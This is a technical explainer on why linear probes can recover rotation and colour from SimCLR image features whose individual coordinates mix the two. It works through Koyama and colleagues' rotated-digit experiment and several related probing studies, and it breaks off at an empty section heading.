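# Why linear probes can read rotation and colour from SimCLR features whose coordinates do not separate them

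## What are SimCLR, linear probes and coordinate structure?

SimCLR is a method for training a neural network to represent images without human labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google Research introduced it in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). The network, called an encoder, turns each image into a long list of numbers, called the image's representation. Training adjusts the encoder until altered copies of the same image get similar representations. Other programs can then use these representations for tasks the encoder wasn't specifically trained for, such as sorting images into categories.

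A picture of a handwritten digit has a colour and an orientation as well as an identity. When the task is to identify the digit, colour and orientation are nuisance attributes, properties the task is meant to ignore. Koyama, Miyato and Fukumizu (2022), in *Invariance-adapted decomposition and Lasso-type contrastive learning*, trained SimCLR, which turns each image into a list of numbers, on coloured, rotated digits. They found no coordinates (single numbers in the list) set aside for colour or for rotation, yet linear regressions on the same lists could predict both to some extent. These findings are mostly compatible, but explaining why requires some definitions.

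### How SimCLR trains an encoder

Training runs on batches of $N$ unlabelled images, with $N$ = 4,096 in the default setting. For each image the program draws two random augmentations, which are alterations such as a crop or a change of colour. Applying them gives two "views" of the image, so $2N$ views in the batch. Every view goes through the same encoder, by default a ResNet-50 (a standard image network), whose output is the representation $h$, a vector of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projection head, then turns $h$ into the projection $z$, which has 128 numbers:

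$$z = W^{(2)}\,\sigma(W^{(1)}h)$$

Here $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are tables of learned weights, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers by zero.

The training loss compares projections by cosine similarity: the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a view $i$ whose partner (the other view of the same image) is $j$, the loss is

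$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. Chen and colleagues call this NT-Xent, for "normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy". It amounts to a multiple-choice test: given view $i$, pick its partner out of the other $2N-1$ views. The fraction is the probability that falls on the right answer, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1. The wrong answers, 8,190 of them at the default batch size, go by the name of negatives. The program averages the loss over every view in the batch and updates encoder and head together.

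The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. For example, a batch of two images gives four views. If view $i$ has similarity 0.8 with its partner and 0.3 with each of the other two, the partner gets a probability of 0.45 at $\tau$ = 1. At $\tau$ = 0.1 it gets 0.99, so the loss is already close to zero. As Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, high temperatures bring the distribution closer to uniform.

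The choice of $\tau$ affects the quality of the representation. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a linear classifier trained on the finished representation reached 59.7% accuracy at $\tau$ = 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1. Better performance on the matching task does not guarantee better features. When Chen and colleagues left out the division by vector length, the network identified the partner correctly about 92% of the time, against 88% for the best normalised version, but the linear classifier's accuracy fell to about 57%.

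After training, users discard the projection head and keep the encoder, so "SimCLR features" normally means the encoder's output $h$ rather than the head's output $z$. Although the loss acts only on $z$, a linear classifier on $h$ beats one on $z$ by more than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the loss pushes $z$ to stay the same under every augmentation, so the head can lose information such as colour and orientation that $h$ keeps. Because $h$ and $z$ are different vectors, a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

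Which attributes come under pressure depends on the augmentations, and the default recipe has three:

- a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of the image's area, resized to the original dimensions and mirrored half of the time;
- colour distortion, which shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue with probability 0.8, and turns the image grey with probability 0.2;
- Gaussian blur, half of the time.

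SimCLR needs both cropping and colour distortion. Two crops of one photograph usually have much the same mix of colours, so without the distortion a network could match them by colour alone and learn nothing about shapes.

SimCLR's standard augmentations do not include rotation, which Chen and colleagues tried in side experiments but left out of their main models. Ordinary SimCLR training therefore discourages the encoder from keeping colour information, but not directly from keeping orientation. Making the encoder disregard orientation too requires adding rotation to the augmentations, and Koyama and colleagues worked with both rotations and colour changes.

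SimCLR is now an old method. In *Lifelong Representations*, Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) credit it and its contemporary MoCo with making contrastive learning popular. Later work includes methods that need no negatives (BYOL, SimSiam, Barlow Twins), masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden patches of an image, and large self-supervised models such as Meta's DINOv3. Researchers still use SimCLR, partly because it is simple. For example, *Self-Supervised Dataset Distillation via Mutual Information Maximization* (2026), on shrinking training sets to a few synthetic images, mainly uses SimCLR.

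### Linear probes and R-squared

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a simple way to find out what information is in a vector of features, such as one with 2,048 numbers. One freezes the network, collects its features $h$ for many images, and trains a linear classifier to predict a label from them. The probe is $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, which computes one weighted sum of the features per class and converts the sums into probabilities. Training the probe changes only $W$ and $b$, not the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers.

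SimCLR's headline score is the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet. The probe reached 69.3% with features from a ResNet-50 and 76.5% with features from a network four times as wide. The second score matches that of a ResNet-50 trained with labels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) still charts the field's progress by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

If the attribute is a quantity, such as the amount of red in a digit, the probe becomes a linear regression:

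$$\hat{y} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_{2048}h_{2048} + b$$

Least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the training images. The probe's output is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so it can combine small contributions from every coordinate. Least squares does not favour solutions that use only a few.

The usual score for a regression is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

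The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average $\bar{y}$. The score is 1 if the probe predicts perfectly and 0 if it does only as well as guessing the average. On new images, the score can be negative if the probe does worse than that.

R-squared is useful because an error on its own is hard to interpret. Suppose a probe predicts the sine of an angle with a mean squared error of 0.05. If the angles are spread evenly over the full circle, their sines have a variance of 0.5 and R-squared is 0.9, which is very good. If the angles only range from −20 to +20 degrees, the variance is about 0.04, and a probe with the same error does worse than always guessing the average.

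A regression with 2,048 weights and a constant can generally fit 2,049 training images exactly, even if the attribute values are random noise. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe that merely overfits a large number of features gives a meaningless result. An attribute therefore counts as linearly decodable only if the probe predicts it on images that were not used to fit its weights.

### Why an angle becomes a sine and a cosine

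A digit turned by 359 degrees looks almost identical to one turned by 1 degree, but the numbers 359 and 1 are near opposite ends of the range from 0 to 360. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) explains that if a single number between 0 and 2π represents each rotation, that number jumps at zero rotation, approaching 0 from one side and 2π from the other. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) avoids this jump because it moves continuously around a circle as θ changes.

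A linear probe cannot predict the angle correctly near the jump from 360 to 0. When a digit turns slowly through a full circle, the image ends up where it started, so $h$ does too, and so does any weighted sum of $h$. If $h$ changes smoothly, that sum cannot climb steadily to 360 and then drop instantly to 0. The probe would make errors there even if $h$ recorded the orientation perfectly, because the errors come from using a target that jumps.

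The solution is to fit two regressions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, and calculate the angle from their predictions. Both are needed because an upright digit and an upside-down one have the same sine, zero, and differ only in cosine. Hue also wraps around, so red is at both ends of the scale. Describing a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue avoids this problem.

### Three claims about one attribute

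"The features contain colour" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

The weakest claim is that $h$ contains information about the colour, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, could recover the colour from $h$. This is also true of the raw pixels. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump holds more information, but a person could recognise the danger in time to run only from the photograph. They also point out that a network can never add information about its input as it passes data from layer to layer. It can, however, put the information into a form that is easier to use.

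The second claim is that a linear probe can read the colour, meaning that one fixed weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to recover it. The third claim, coordinate structure, is that colour and rotation have separate sets of coordinates, so the colour coordinates change when the colour changes but not when the digit rotates.

A linear probe can read two attributes perfectly from a code whose coordinates do not separate them. Let $c$ be a number for colour and $r$ a number for tilt, unrelated to each other and both averaging zero. One encoder outputs the code $(c, r)$, and another outputs $(c+r,\ c-r)$. A linear probe gets an R-squared of 1 on either code, because half the sum of the second code's coordinates is $c$ and half their difference is $r$. But in the second code, changing either attribute alone changes both coordinates, so neither coordinate represents only colour or only tilt.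 The two codes differ only by a change of basis, which describes the same vectors with new coordinates that are linear combinations of the old ones. A linear probe can account for this change by using different weights.

A code can also contain information that a linear probe cannot read. Let $s$ be +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones, with equal numbers of each and colour $c$ unrelated to the digit, and let the code be $(s \cdot c,\ s)$. Multiplying the two coordinates gives exactly $c$. But the best R-squared for predicting $c$ from a weighted sum of them is 0, because any weight on $s \cdot c$ that makes the prediction rise with $c$ for even digits makes it fall at the same rate for odd ones.

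A linear probe may fail to read a factor even when one coordinate is reserved for it. For example, a coordinate that holds the angle in degrees, from 0 to 360, and responds to nothing else is ideal as coordinate structure. But if the angles are spread evenly round the circle, a linear probe on that coordinate gets an R-squared of about 0.61 for the sine and exactly 0 for the cosine.

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) give terms for the last two properties in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*. They call a representation explicit when a simple mapping, such as a linear one, can recover an attribute's value from the whole feature vector. They call it modular when each coordinate carries information about at most one attribute. Both properties come in degrees, and researchers have scores for each. Ridgeway and Mozer measure them separately because a modular representation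 can still leave out an attribute altogether.

They also considered a third property, compactness, which means that only one or a few coordinates carry a given attribute, but they decided not to require it. Their example was orientation, which is better encoded as a sine and a cosine than as a bare angle, even though the pair takes up two coordinates instead of one.

The word "disentangled" causes much of the confusion here. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, report that it has no agreed definition and that some researchers use it to mean modularity alone. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also treats modularity as the property that corresponds to disentanglement. By that definition, the toy code $(c+r,\ c-r)$ is fully entangled, even though a linear probe reads both attributes from it without error.

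## What did the experiment with coloured, rotated digits find?

Koyama and colleagues, who presented the work as a poster at a workshop of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, were mainly interested in their own loss and used SimCLR as the comparison. They wanted an encoder with coordinate structure, and by their measurements their loss produced one and SimCLR did not. The numbers, once interpreted, support the reported success of linear regressions in predicting colour from the SimCLR code, but the reported success with rotation does not fit the test described.

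### What "invariance-adapted" means

Let $h$ be an encoder that gives every image a different list of $n$ numbers, so that an inverse $h^{-1}$ can turn a list back into its image. Take any list $w$, turn it back into an image, apply an augmentation $T$ and encode the result. Coordinate $i$ is insensitive to $T$ if it always comes out as it went in:

$$h_i\big(T(h^{-1}(w))\big) = w_i \quad \text{for every } w$$

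Koyama and colleagues call a code invariance-adapted if every augmentation $T$ has a set of coordinates $A_T$ that satisfy this equation, while each coordinate outside the set changes for at least one $w$. Any invertible code meets this definition as written, because $A_T$ can be empty, but the rest of their text makes clear that $A_T$ should hold everything that $T$ leaves unchanged. The toy code $(c+r,\ c-r)$ fails that requirement, because both coordinates change when only the colour changes.

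When the augmentations are rotations and colour changes, the coordinates of an invariance-adapted code fall into at most four groups: those changed by neither, those changed only by rotation, those changed only by colour, and those changed by both. Earlier theory divided a code into two parts, what no augmentation changes and everything else. The finer groups are called "invariance-frequencies", by analogy with Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into patterns according to how they respond to a shift. For example, if a list of four numbers is shifted by two places, wrapping round at the end, the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) stay the same, and the other two Fourier patterns change sign.

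The definition permits coordinates that respond to both rotation and colour, although coordinate structure rules them out. Koyama and colleagues expected to find no such coordinates for the digits, because rotating a digit and recolouring it seemed unrelated.

### A loss that favours particular coordinates

Their loss replaces SimCLR's cosine similarity with a sum of absolute differences between coordinates, the L1 distance. In its basic form it is

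$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h(T(X)) - h(X)\|_1/\tau\,\big] - H(h(X))$$

where $X$ is an image and $T(X)$ an altered copy. The first term pulls the two codes together. The function $H$, which could be entropy, measures how spread out the codes are, and it stops the encoder from giving every image the same code. Statisticians know penalties on absolute values as the lasso, a method that tends to set many quantities to exactly zero. Here the hope is that most coordinates of the two codes will agree exactly and a few will absorb the change. Cosine similarity has no such preference, because it stays the same if one rotates all the codes together.

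The first test of the loss used artificial data where the right answer was known. The data had 5,000 points, each with six hidden numbers that a random matrix turned into twelve visible ones. Every augmentation scrambled some of the hidden numbers and left the others alone. Training used only pairs of visible points, before and after an augmentation, and a penalty for poor reconstruction replaced $H$. For every augmentation, the learned code had the same pattern of moving and fixed coordinates as the hidden numbers, apart from their order.

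That test did not include SimCLR, and its data was built to have coordinate structure. It shows that the loss can find separate axes when they exist and the encoder is linear. The supporting proof is also limited to linear augmentations, and it uses a stricter penalty that counts how many coordinates change. Koyama and colleagues left the nonlinear case to future work, so for images the argument rests on experiments.

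### The digits and the training

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit was 32 by 32 pixels, at a random angle anywhere in the full circle and in a random fully saturated hue. With three colour channels, that makes 3,072 numbers per image. There were two augmentations:

- a further random rotation of up to half a turn;
- a colour jitter that could change the hue to any other hue and the brightness by up to a half.

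Training used no random crops. The two images in each training pair differed in rotation and colour, the same properties that linear regressions were later used to predict.

The encoder, a ResNet, produced 512 numbers in 16 groups of 32. Training was steadier with groups than with a flat list, so the final version used the group lasso. It measures the ordinary Euclidean distance within each group and adds up the 16 results:

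$$d(z, z') = \sum_{k=1}^{16} \|z_k - z'_k\|_2$$

This distance favours changes that leave whole groups alone. Within a group it has no preferred axes, since Euclidean distance is the same in any rotated set of coordinates. The loss for the digits then has nearly the same form as SimCLR's multiple-choice test, with distance in place of similarity:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(-d(h(T(X)),\,h(X))/\tau)}{\mathbb{E}_{X'}\exp(-d(h(T(X)),\,h(X'))/\tau)}\right]$$

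Here $X'$ stands for other images, and the encoder learns to match an altered copy with its original, whereas SimCLR matches two altered copies with each other. Training ran for 250 epochs (passes through the data) at a very low temperature of 0.001. At this temperature, if another image's code is 0.01 farther away than the right one, its weight in the fraction is about 22,000 times smaller. The loss can therefore be close to zero while the codes of a digit and its recoloured copy still differ noticeably.

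Koyama and colleagues describe the SimCLR baseline in much less detail. They mention no projection head or separate temperature for it, and they evaluated "the final output layer" of the encoder. If there was no head, the loss acted directly on the 512 numbers that the regressions later used, and those numbers are closer to the projection $z$ than to the representation $h$. Finding colour in them would then be more surprising, since $z$ tends to lose more information than $h$. The same three researchers gave SimCLR its original head in a companion study later that year, so we can't tell from their usual practice whether they used one here.

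### Which coordinates changed?

To see what each coordinate responds to, Koyama and colleagues applied random rotations and, separately, random colour changes to many images, and plotted the absolute change in all 512 coordinates with one line per image. In the group-lasso code, the coordinates that changed under rotation did not change under colour changes, and vice versa. Some coordinates did not change under either, although the code used almost all 512. The corresponding plots for SimCLR show no such division, and the researchers report "no apparent structure" in them.

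They also reduced the comparison to a single score. For each coordinate $i$, let $p_i$ be its normalised average squared change under rotation, and $q_i$ the same under colour changes. The overlap score is

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_{i=1}^{512} p_i\,q_i$$

The score is 0 if no coordinate responds to both rotation and colour. SimCLR scored 0.0016 (± 0.0001) and the group lasso scored 0.00012 (± 0.00001), about thirteen times lower.

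Both scores are small, but SimCLR's does not show that it nearly separated the two attributes. The published results include no baseline for comparison, but one is easy to calculate if the $p_i$ sum to 1 and so do the $q_i$. If the changes caused by rotation and by colour are each spread evenly over the code's 512 coordinates, every $p_i$ and $q_i$ is 1/512, and the score is 512 × (1/512)², or about 0.00195. Uneven changes give the same score on average, as long as the coordinates that respond most to rotation are no more or less likely than others to respond to colour. SimCLR's score is 82% of this baseline, and the group lasso's is 6%.

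The 82% might reflect a faint separation. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of the coordinates respond mainly to rotation and the other half mainly to colour. SimCLR's score would then mean that about 71% of the change from each attribute falls in its own half and 29% in the other. For the group lasso, the split would be about 98% to 2%.

All of this depends on how Koyama and colleagues normalised the lists, which they don't specify. If they scaled each list to have length one, evenly spread changes would score 1 and 0.0016 would mean almost perfect separation in SimCLR, but their plots make that reading very unlikely.

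### What the linear regressions recovered

The researchers then fitted linear models to the frozen codes, using logistic regression for the digit's identity and ordinary linear regression for its angle and colour. They fitted the same models to raw pixels.

| Predicted attribute | Group lasso | SimCLR | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (accuracy, higher is better) | 0.5836 ± 0.0013 | 0.6091 ± 0.0015 | 0.5175 ± 0.0027 |
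| Angle (error, lower is better) | 0.0102 ± 0.0002 | 0.0245 ± 0.0023 | 42.4783 ± 31.6392 |
| Colour (error, lower is better) | 0.0037 ± 0.0001 | 0.0175 ± 0.0001 | 9.4576 ± 4.5193 |

SimCLR did slightly better than the group lasso on the digits and worse on angle and colour. Its colour error, 0.0175, was nearly five times as large. The table doesn't give the error from always guessing the average colour, so we can't tell whether 0.0175 is good in itself.

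As a digit's hue goes once round the colour circle, its amount of red is 1 for a third of the way, 0 for another third, and changes steadily between the two over the remaining third. Green and blue do the same at different points of the circle. With hues spread evenly, each channel has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 4/9, so its variance is 4/9 − 1/4 = 7/36, or about 0.194. If the reported error is a mean squared error per channel, SimCLR's R-squared is 1 − 0.0175/0.194, or about 0.91, and the group lasso's is about 0.98.

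Koyama and colleagues describe the target of the colour regression in two ways, so it is unclear which one they used. In the main text and the table's caption, the target is the difference in colour between two images, predicted from both codes. In the appendix, it is the colour of one image, predicted from that image's code. SimCLR's R-squared is 0.91 if the target is the colour of one image. If it is the difference between two independent colours, the variance is twice as large and R-squared would be about 0.96. R-squared is higher still if the error is a total over the three channels instead of an average. Extra brightness changes in the test images would alter these figures somewhat, but on any of these readings a linear probe recovers most of the variation in colour from the SimCLR code.

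The regression on raw pixels had a colour error above 9, far worse than the 0.19 or 0.39, depending on the target, that a constant guess would have had. Koyama and colleagues note that it failed to produce reasonable outputs outside its training set, which sounds like overfitting. A pair of images has 6,144 pixel values, compared with 1,024 numbers for a pair of codes, so the pixel regression had six times as many weights to fit.

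The raw pixels contain colour in a form that a linear probe can read. On a black background, the sum of the red channel over the whole image is the amount of red multiplied by the amount of ink. This weighted sum of the pixels tracks redness, apart from differences between thick and thin digits. A regression with some protection against overfitting could probably have found it. The probe's failure on raw pixels is therefore weak evidence of how much SimCLR's training contributed, and the experiment had no untrained network of the same shape for comparison.

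### The problem with the angle test

For the angle, they took an image $x$ and made two copies of it, one turned by $\eta_1$ and the other by $\eta_2$. They joined the codes of the copies into one list of 1,024 numbers, and trained a linear regression to predict $\sin(\eta_1-\eta_2)$ from it. Any linear regression on such a list has the form

$$\hat{y} = w\cdot h(x_1) + v\cdot h(x_2) + b$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two copies. The prediction is a number calculated from the first copy plus a number calculated from the second. Nothing in it depends on the two together.

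The angle between two copies does depend on the two together. Write $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the orientations that the digit has in the two copies. Then

$$\sin(\eta_1-\eta_2) = \sin(\alpha_1-\alpha_2) = \sin\alpha_1\cos\alpha_2 - \cos\alpha_1\sin\alpha_2$$

Each term on the right is a product of something from one copy and something from the other. The original image had a random orientation before it was copied, so seeing a digit at 80 degrees in $x_1$ doesn't show how far $x_2$ is turned relative to it. The same is true of $x_2$ on its own. The target is therefore uncorrelated with every function of $x_1$ and every function of $x_2$, and so with every sum of the two.

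The best a linear regression can do is predict the average, which is zero. If the two turns are independent and uniform over the full circle, or over the half circle that the training augmentations used, the sine has a variance of 1/2. The lowest possible mean squared error is then 0.5 and the highest possible R-squared is 0, even for an ideal code made up of exactly the sine and cosine of each digit's orientation. As with the code $(s \cdot c,\ s)$, the answer requires a multiplication, which a weighted sum can't do.

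The reported errors are 0.0245 for SimCLR and 0.0102 for the group lasso, at least twenty times lower than the test as described allows.

Perhaps the error is not a mean squared error. Mean absolute error and root mean squared error wouldn't explain it either, because their lowest possible values would be about 0.64 and 0.71. It would have to be a less standard measure, such as a squared error divided by a further constant.

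The angles may have covered a narrower range. If both rotations were between 0 and 14 degrees, the sine of their difference would always be small, and always guessing zero would give a squared error of about 0.01. The low errors would then be no evidence that the regression had recovered the angle.

A narrower range of turns could also make the test fair, but only if the digits started upright. Each copy's orientation would then show how far it had been turned, and for moderate angles the sine of the difference is close to a sum of two separate parts. With turns between 0 and 90 degrees, the best possible squared error would be about 0.003 and the variance of the target about 0.30. SimCLR's R-squared would then be about 0.92 and the group lasso's about 0.97. With turns of up to 180 degrees, the best possible error rises to about 0.095, again too high to fit the table. But the digits in this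 dataset were supposed to have random orientations, so this explanation works only if the angle test used different images from the ones described.

Koyama and colleagues report nothing that settles the matter. For now, the angle errors are weak evidence that a linear probe can read rotation from this SimCLR code, or that the group lasso has an advantage. A simpler test would avoid the problem by making the digits upright, turning each one by a known angle, and predicting the sine and cosine of that angle from a single code.

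The colour test does not have this difficulty. The difference in redness between two images is one image's redness minus the other's, and each term depends on only one image, so a linear regression can predict the difference as well as it can predict each image's colour.

### The suggestion of a hidden structure

Koyama and colleagues observe that the SimCLR code can predict angle and colour to some extent despite its lack of visible divisions, "possibly indicating the presence of a hidden invisible structure underneath the representation". They offer this as a conjecture, and did not look for a change of basis that would separate colour from rotation in the SimCLR code. They trained a decoder to turn codes back into pictures only for the group-lasso encoder, and it reproduced the shape, orientation and colour of the digits well.

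In *Unsupervised Learning of Equivariant Structure from Sequences*, Miyato, Koyama and Fukumizu (2022) trained an encoder and decoder on short sequences in which a digit rotates, changes hue and moves, each at a steady speed. For each sequence, their method estimates a matrix $M$ that takes the code of one frame to the code of the next, and uses the same matrix to predict later frames. After training, they found a single change of basis that brings the matrices from all the sequences into block form, so each block of coordinates changes independently of the others. When they applied one set of blocks at a time and decoded the result, only one attribute of the picture changed.

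That model's code did contain separate blocks for rotation and colour, even though its individual coordinates mixed the two. But its training required a linear map from each frame's code to the next, and SimCLR's training does not, so we can't assume the result holds for SimCLR.

The same study includes SimCLR, trained to match any two frames from the same sequence, as a "minimum performance" baseline. Miyato and colleagues expected little from it on this task. From the joined codes of two consecutive frames, a linear regression predicted the sine and cosine of the speed of rotation, and likewise of the speed of the hue change. They measured success by 1 − R-squared, which does not depend on units and where 1 is chance level. They plotted SimCLR's scores without giving figures, and reported that their own method did better. The regression again adds a part from one frame to a part from the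 other, so it can work only to the extent that the starting angle or hue is predictable. If a digit were known to start upright, for example, its speed of rotation could be read from the second frame alone.

*Neural Fourier Transform* (Koyama, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2023), a later extension, again used rotated digits, but with random angles over the full circle. Its encoder learned from pairs of images and the known angle between them, and its code had a prescribed block for each rotational frequency. SimCLR was again a baseline, but only for classifying the images, so the study adds no measurement of how well a linear probe can read the angle from SimCLR features.

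## Do other studies find readable attributes and mixed coordinates in SimCLR?

Other researchers have probed SimCLR encoders on photographs and rendered objects, and their results support only some of the findings from the coloured digits. Probes usually recover something about orientation, and individual coordinates respond to several attributes at once. Linear probes recover colour less reliably, with an R-squared that ranges from about 0 to nearly 1 depending on the training and the images. Many of the published figures also come from nonlinear probes, which can recover information that linear probes cannot.

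### Naming an alteration from the features

Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Substance or Style*, tested whether an encoder's features reveal how someone has altered a photograph. They applied 30 alterations to ImageNet photographs, one at a time, including blur, noise, a hue shift, overlaid text and the style of a painting. They froze the encoder and trained a probe to identify the alteration, if any, from the features alone. Guessing among the 31 options would be right about 3% of the time.

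Their SimCLR encoder, trained on 300 million images, gives a representation $h$ of 1,024 numbers and a projection $z$ of 128. They tried a linear probe and a probe with one wide hidden layer on each:

| Features | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Representation $h$ | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| Projection $z$ | 72.2% | 82.8% |

Most of what the probes could learn about the alterations from $h$ is therefore linearly decodable. The projection $z$ holds less, and a linear probe misses more of what remains. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by about 5 points on $h$ and 11 on $z$. The lower accuracy on $z$ isn't explained by its having fewer dimensions, because when Rashtchian and colleagues passed both vectors through a hidden layer of only 128 units, $h$ still scored 90.7% and $z$ 75.8%.

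A harder version of the test grouped the alterations into nine categories, plus one for unaltered photographs, and included 15 alterations absent from the probe's training data. The linear probe on $h$ classified 86.8% of the images correctly, and adding the wide hidden layer raised that only to 87.0%. But many of the new alterations were hard to classify. On new painting styles, a probe with a hidden layer was right 54% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

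SimCLR is weakest on colour, and Rashtchian and colleagues describe it as fairly invariant to hue, saturation and brightness. They compared six encoders using a probe with a hidden layer, and SimCLR had the lowest accuracy, at 93.1% against 98.3% for the best. Most of its shortfall came from shifted hues, brightening and increased saturation. The probe classified 45% of the hue-shifted photographs as unaltered. Since all 31 versions were equally common, hue shifts account for about a fifth of SimCLR's errors. SimCLR's augmentations also include blur, but the probe detected blur about as well from SimCLR as from the other encoders.

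In this test, a probe has to detect whether a photograph's colours have been changed, which is harder than identifying the colours. A green car might have been green originally, or it might be a red car with its hue shifted. Features could therefore record every hue exactly and still not be enough for a probe to detect the change. But encoders that learned by filling in hidden patches of images did better than SimCLR on the same photographs, so this ambiguity can't fully explain SimCLR's result. SimCLR's features seem to hold less information about colour, or to hold it in a form that is harder to use.

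### Rotation and colour of rendered objects

3DIEBench contains about 2.5 million images whose rotation and colours are known exactly. Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023) introduced it in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*. They rendered more than 52,000 three-dimensional objects 50 times each, every time rotating the object randomly by up to 90 degrees either way about each of three axes and choosing random hues for the floor and the light.

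They trained one SimCLR encoder to match different renderings of the same object, which differed in rotation and hue, as the paired digits did. They trained another to match two copies of a single rendering, altered with standard image augmentations, so both copies had the same pose and original colours. The scores below are R-squared on objects that neither the encoder nor the probe had seen. The last column is for networks trained with labels to predict each attribute.

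| Attribute | Probe | SimCLR, partners differ in rotation and hue | SimCLR, partners share rotation and hue | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Three-layer network | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Floor and light hue | Linear | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Only the hue figures come from a linear probe. For rotation, a three-layer network receives the codes of two renderings of one object and predicts the rotation from one to the other. This network can multiply information from the two codes, so the test avoids the problem with the angle test on the digits. But it doesn't show how much of the 0.50 a linear probe could recover.

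A linear probe predicts hue much better when both images in a training pair come from the same rendering (R-squared 0.83) than when their hues differ (0.30). The choice of pairs hardly affects rotation, perhaps because the pose of an unfamiliar object is hard to read in any case. Even the network trained with labels reached only 0.76. The encoder that keeps more hue is worse at identifying the object's class, with a linear probe accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 86.7% for the encoder trained to match different renderings.

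The hue scores may understate how much hue information the codes contain. Garrido and colleagues treat hue as a number between 0 and 1, which jumps from one end to the other at red. A linear probe on a code that recorded hue perfectly, but only as a sine and a cosine, would get an R-squared of about 0.61 on that target. The 0.30 is still well below that, and further below the roughly 0.91 that the digit experiment implies for SimCLR.

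Rotation is again harder to read from the projection $z$ than from the representation $h$. With the same kind of three-layer probe, the R-squared for rotation is 0.50 on $h$ and 0.23 on $z$.

Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari (2025), in *seq-JEPA*, trained SimCLR on 3DIEBench again as a baseline. They followed the protocol of Garrido and colleagues, which uses a nonlinear probe for rotation. Their SimCLR scored 0.35 for the rotation between two renderings and 0.54 for the rotation of a single one. The relative score is expected to be lower, because an error about either rendering makes the answer wrong. But it is also well below the earlier 0.50. Ghaemi and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 2,000, but the earlier SimCLR had already reached 0.48 by its thousandth epoch, so something else in the set-up must account for most of the gap. Differences of about 0.1 between studies therefore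 shouldn't be given much weight.

They also trained regressors to predict the difference in augmentation between two views of a small photograph from their features. For colour changes, SimCLR's R-squared was 0.18 on CIFAR-100 and 0.08 on Tiny ImageNet. For crops, it was 0.56 and 0.30. These regressors were trained on pairs of views, so a linear probe on a single view might give a different result, but the scores fit the pattern in which colour is predicted less accurately than geometry.

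### How to score explicitness and modularity

None of these experiments examined single coordinates. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2021) did so in *Self-Supervised Learning Disentangled Group Representation as Feature* by scoring SimCLR on several measures, including Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness and modularity.

Explicitness is a linear-probe score for attributes with separate values, such as shape, which can be cube, cylinder or sphere. For each value, a logistic regression is trained on the whole code to detect that value in an image. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the value above a random image without it, averaged over values and attributes. Perfect classifiers score 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

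Modularity looks at one coordinate at a time. Let $m_{i,f}$ be the mutual information between coordinate $i$ and attribute $f$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let $f^*$ be the attribute about which coordinate $i$ carries the most information, and let $N$ be the number of attributes. The coordinate's score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{f \neq f^*}\left(\frac{m_{i,f}}{m_{i,f^*}}\right)^2$$

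and the modularity of the code is the average over its coordinates. A coordinate that carries information about only one attribute scores 1. One that carries equal amounts about all of them scores 0. Squaring the ratios makes the score lenient: a coordinate with one bit of information about rotation and half a bit about each of two other attributes still gets 0.75.

The toy codes from earlier show how far explicitness and modularity can diverge. Let $c$ and $r$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The code $(c, r)$ scores 1 on both. The code $(c+r,\ c-r)$ still scores 1 on explicitness, but it scores 0 on modularity because each coordinate carries half a bit of information about each of $c$ and $r$.

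Wang and colleagues report three other relevant scores. The first is the accuracy of a linear classifier in predicting each attribute's value. The second is the accuracy of gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method that makes each decision by comparing a single coordinate with a threshold. The third, the interventional robustness score, also concerns modularity. It measures the largest shift in the coordinates that are supposed to represent one attribute when that attribute is held fixed and the others are changed. A higher score means a smaller shift.

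### High explicitness, middling modularity

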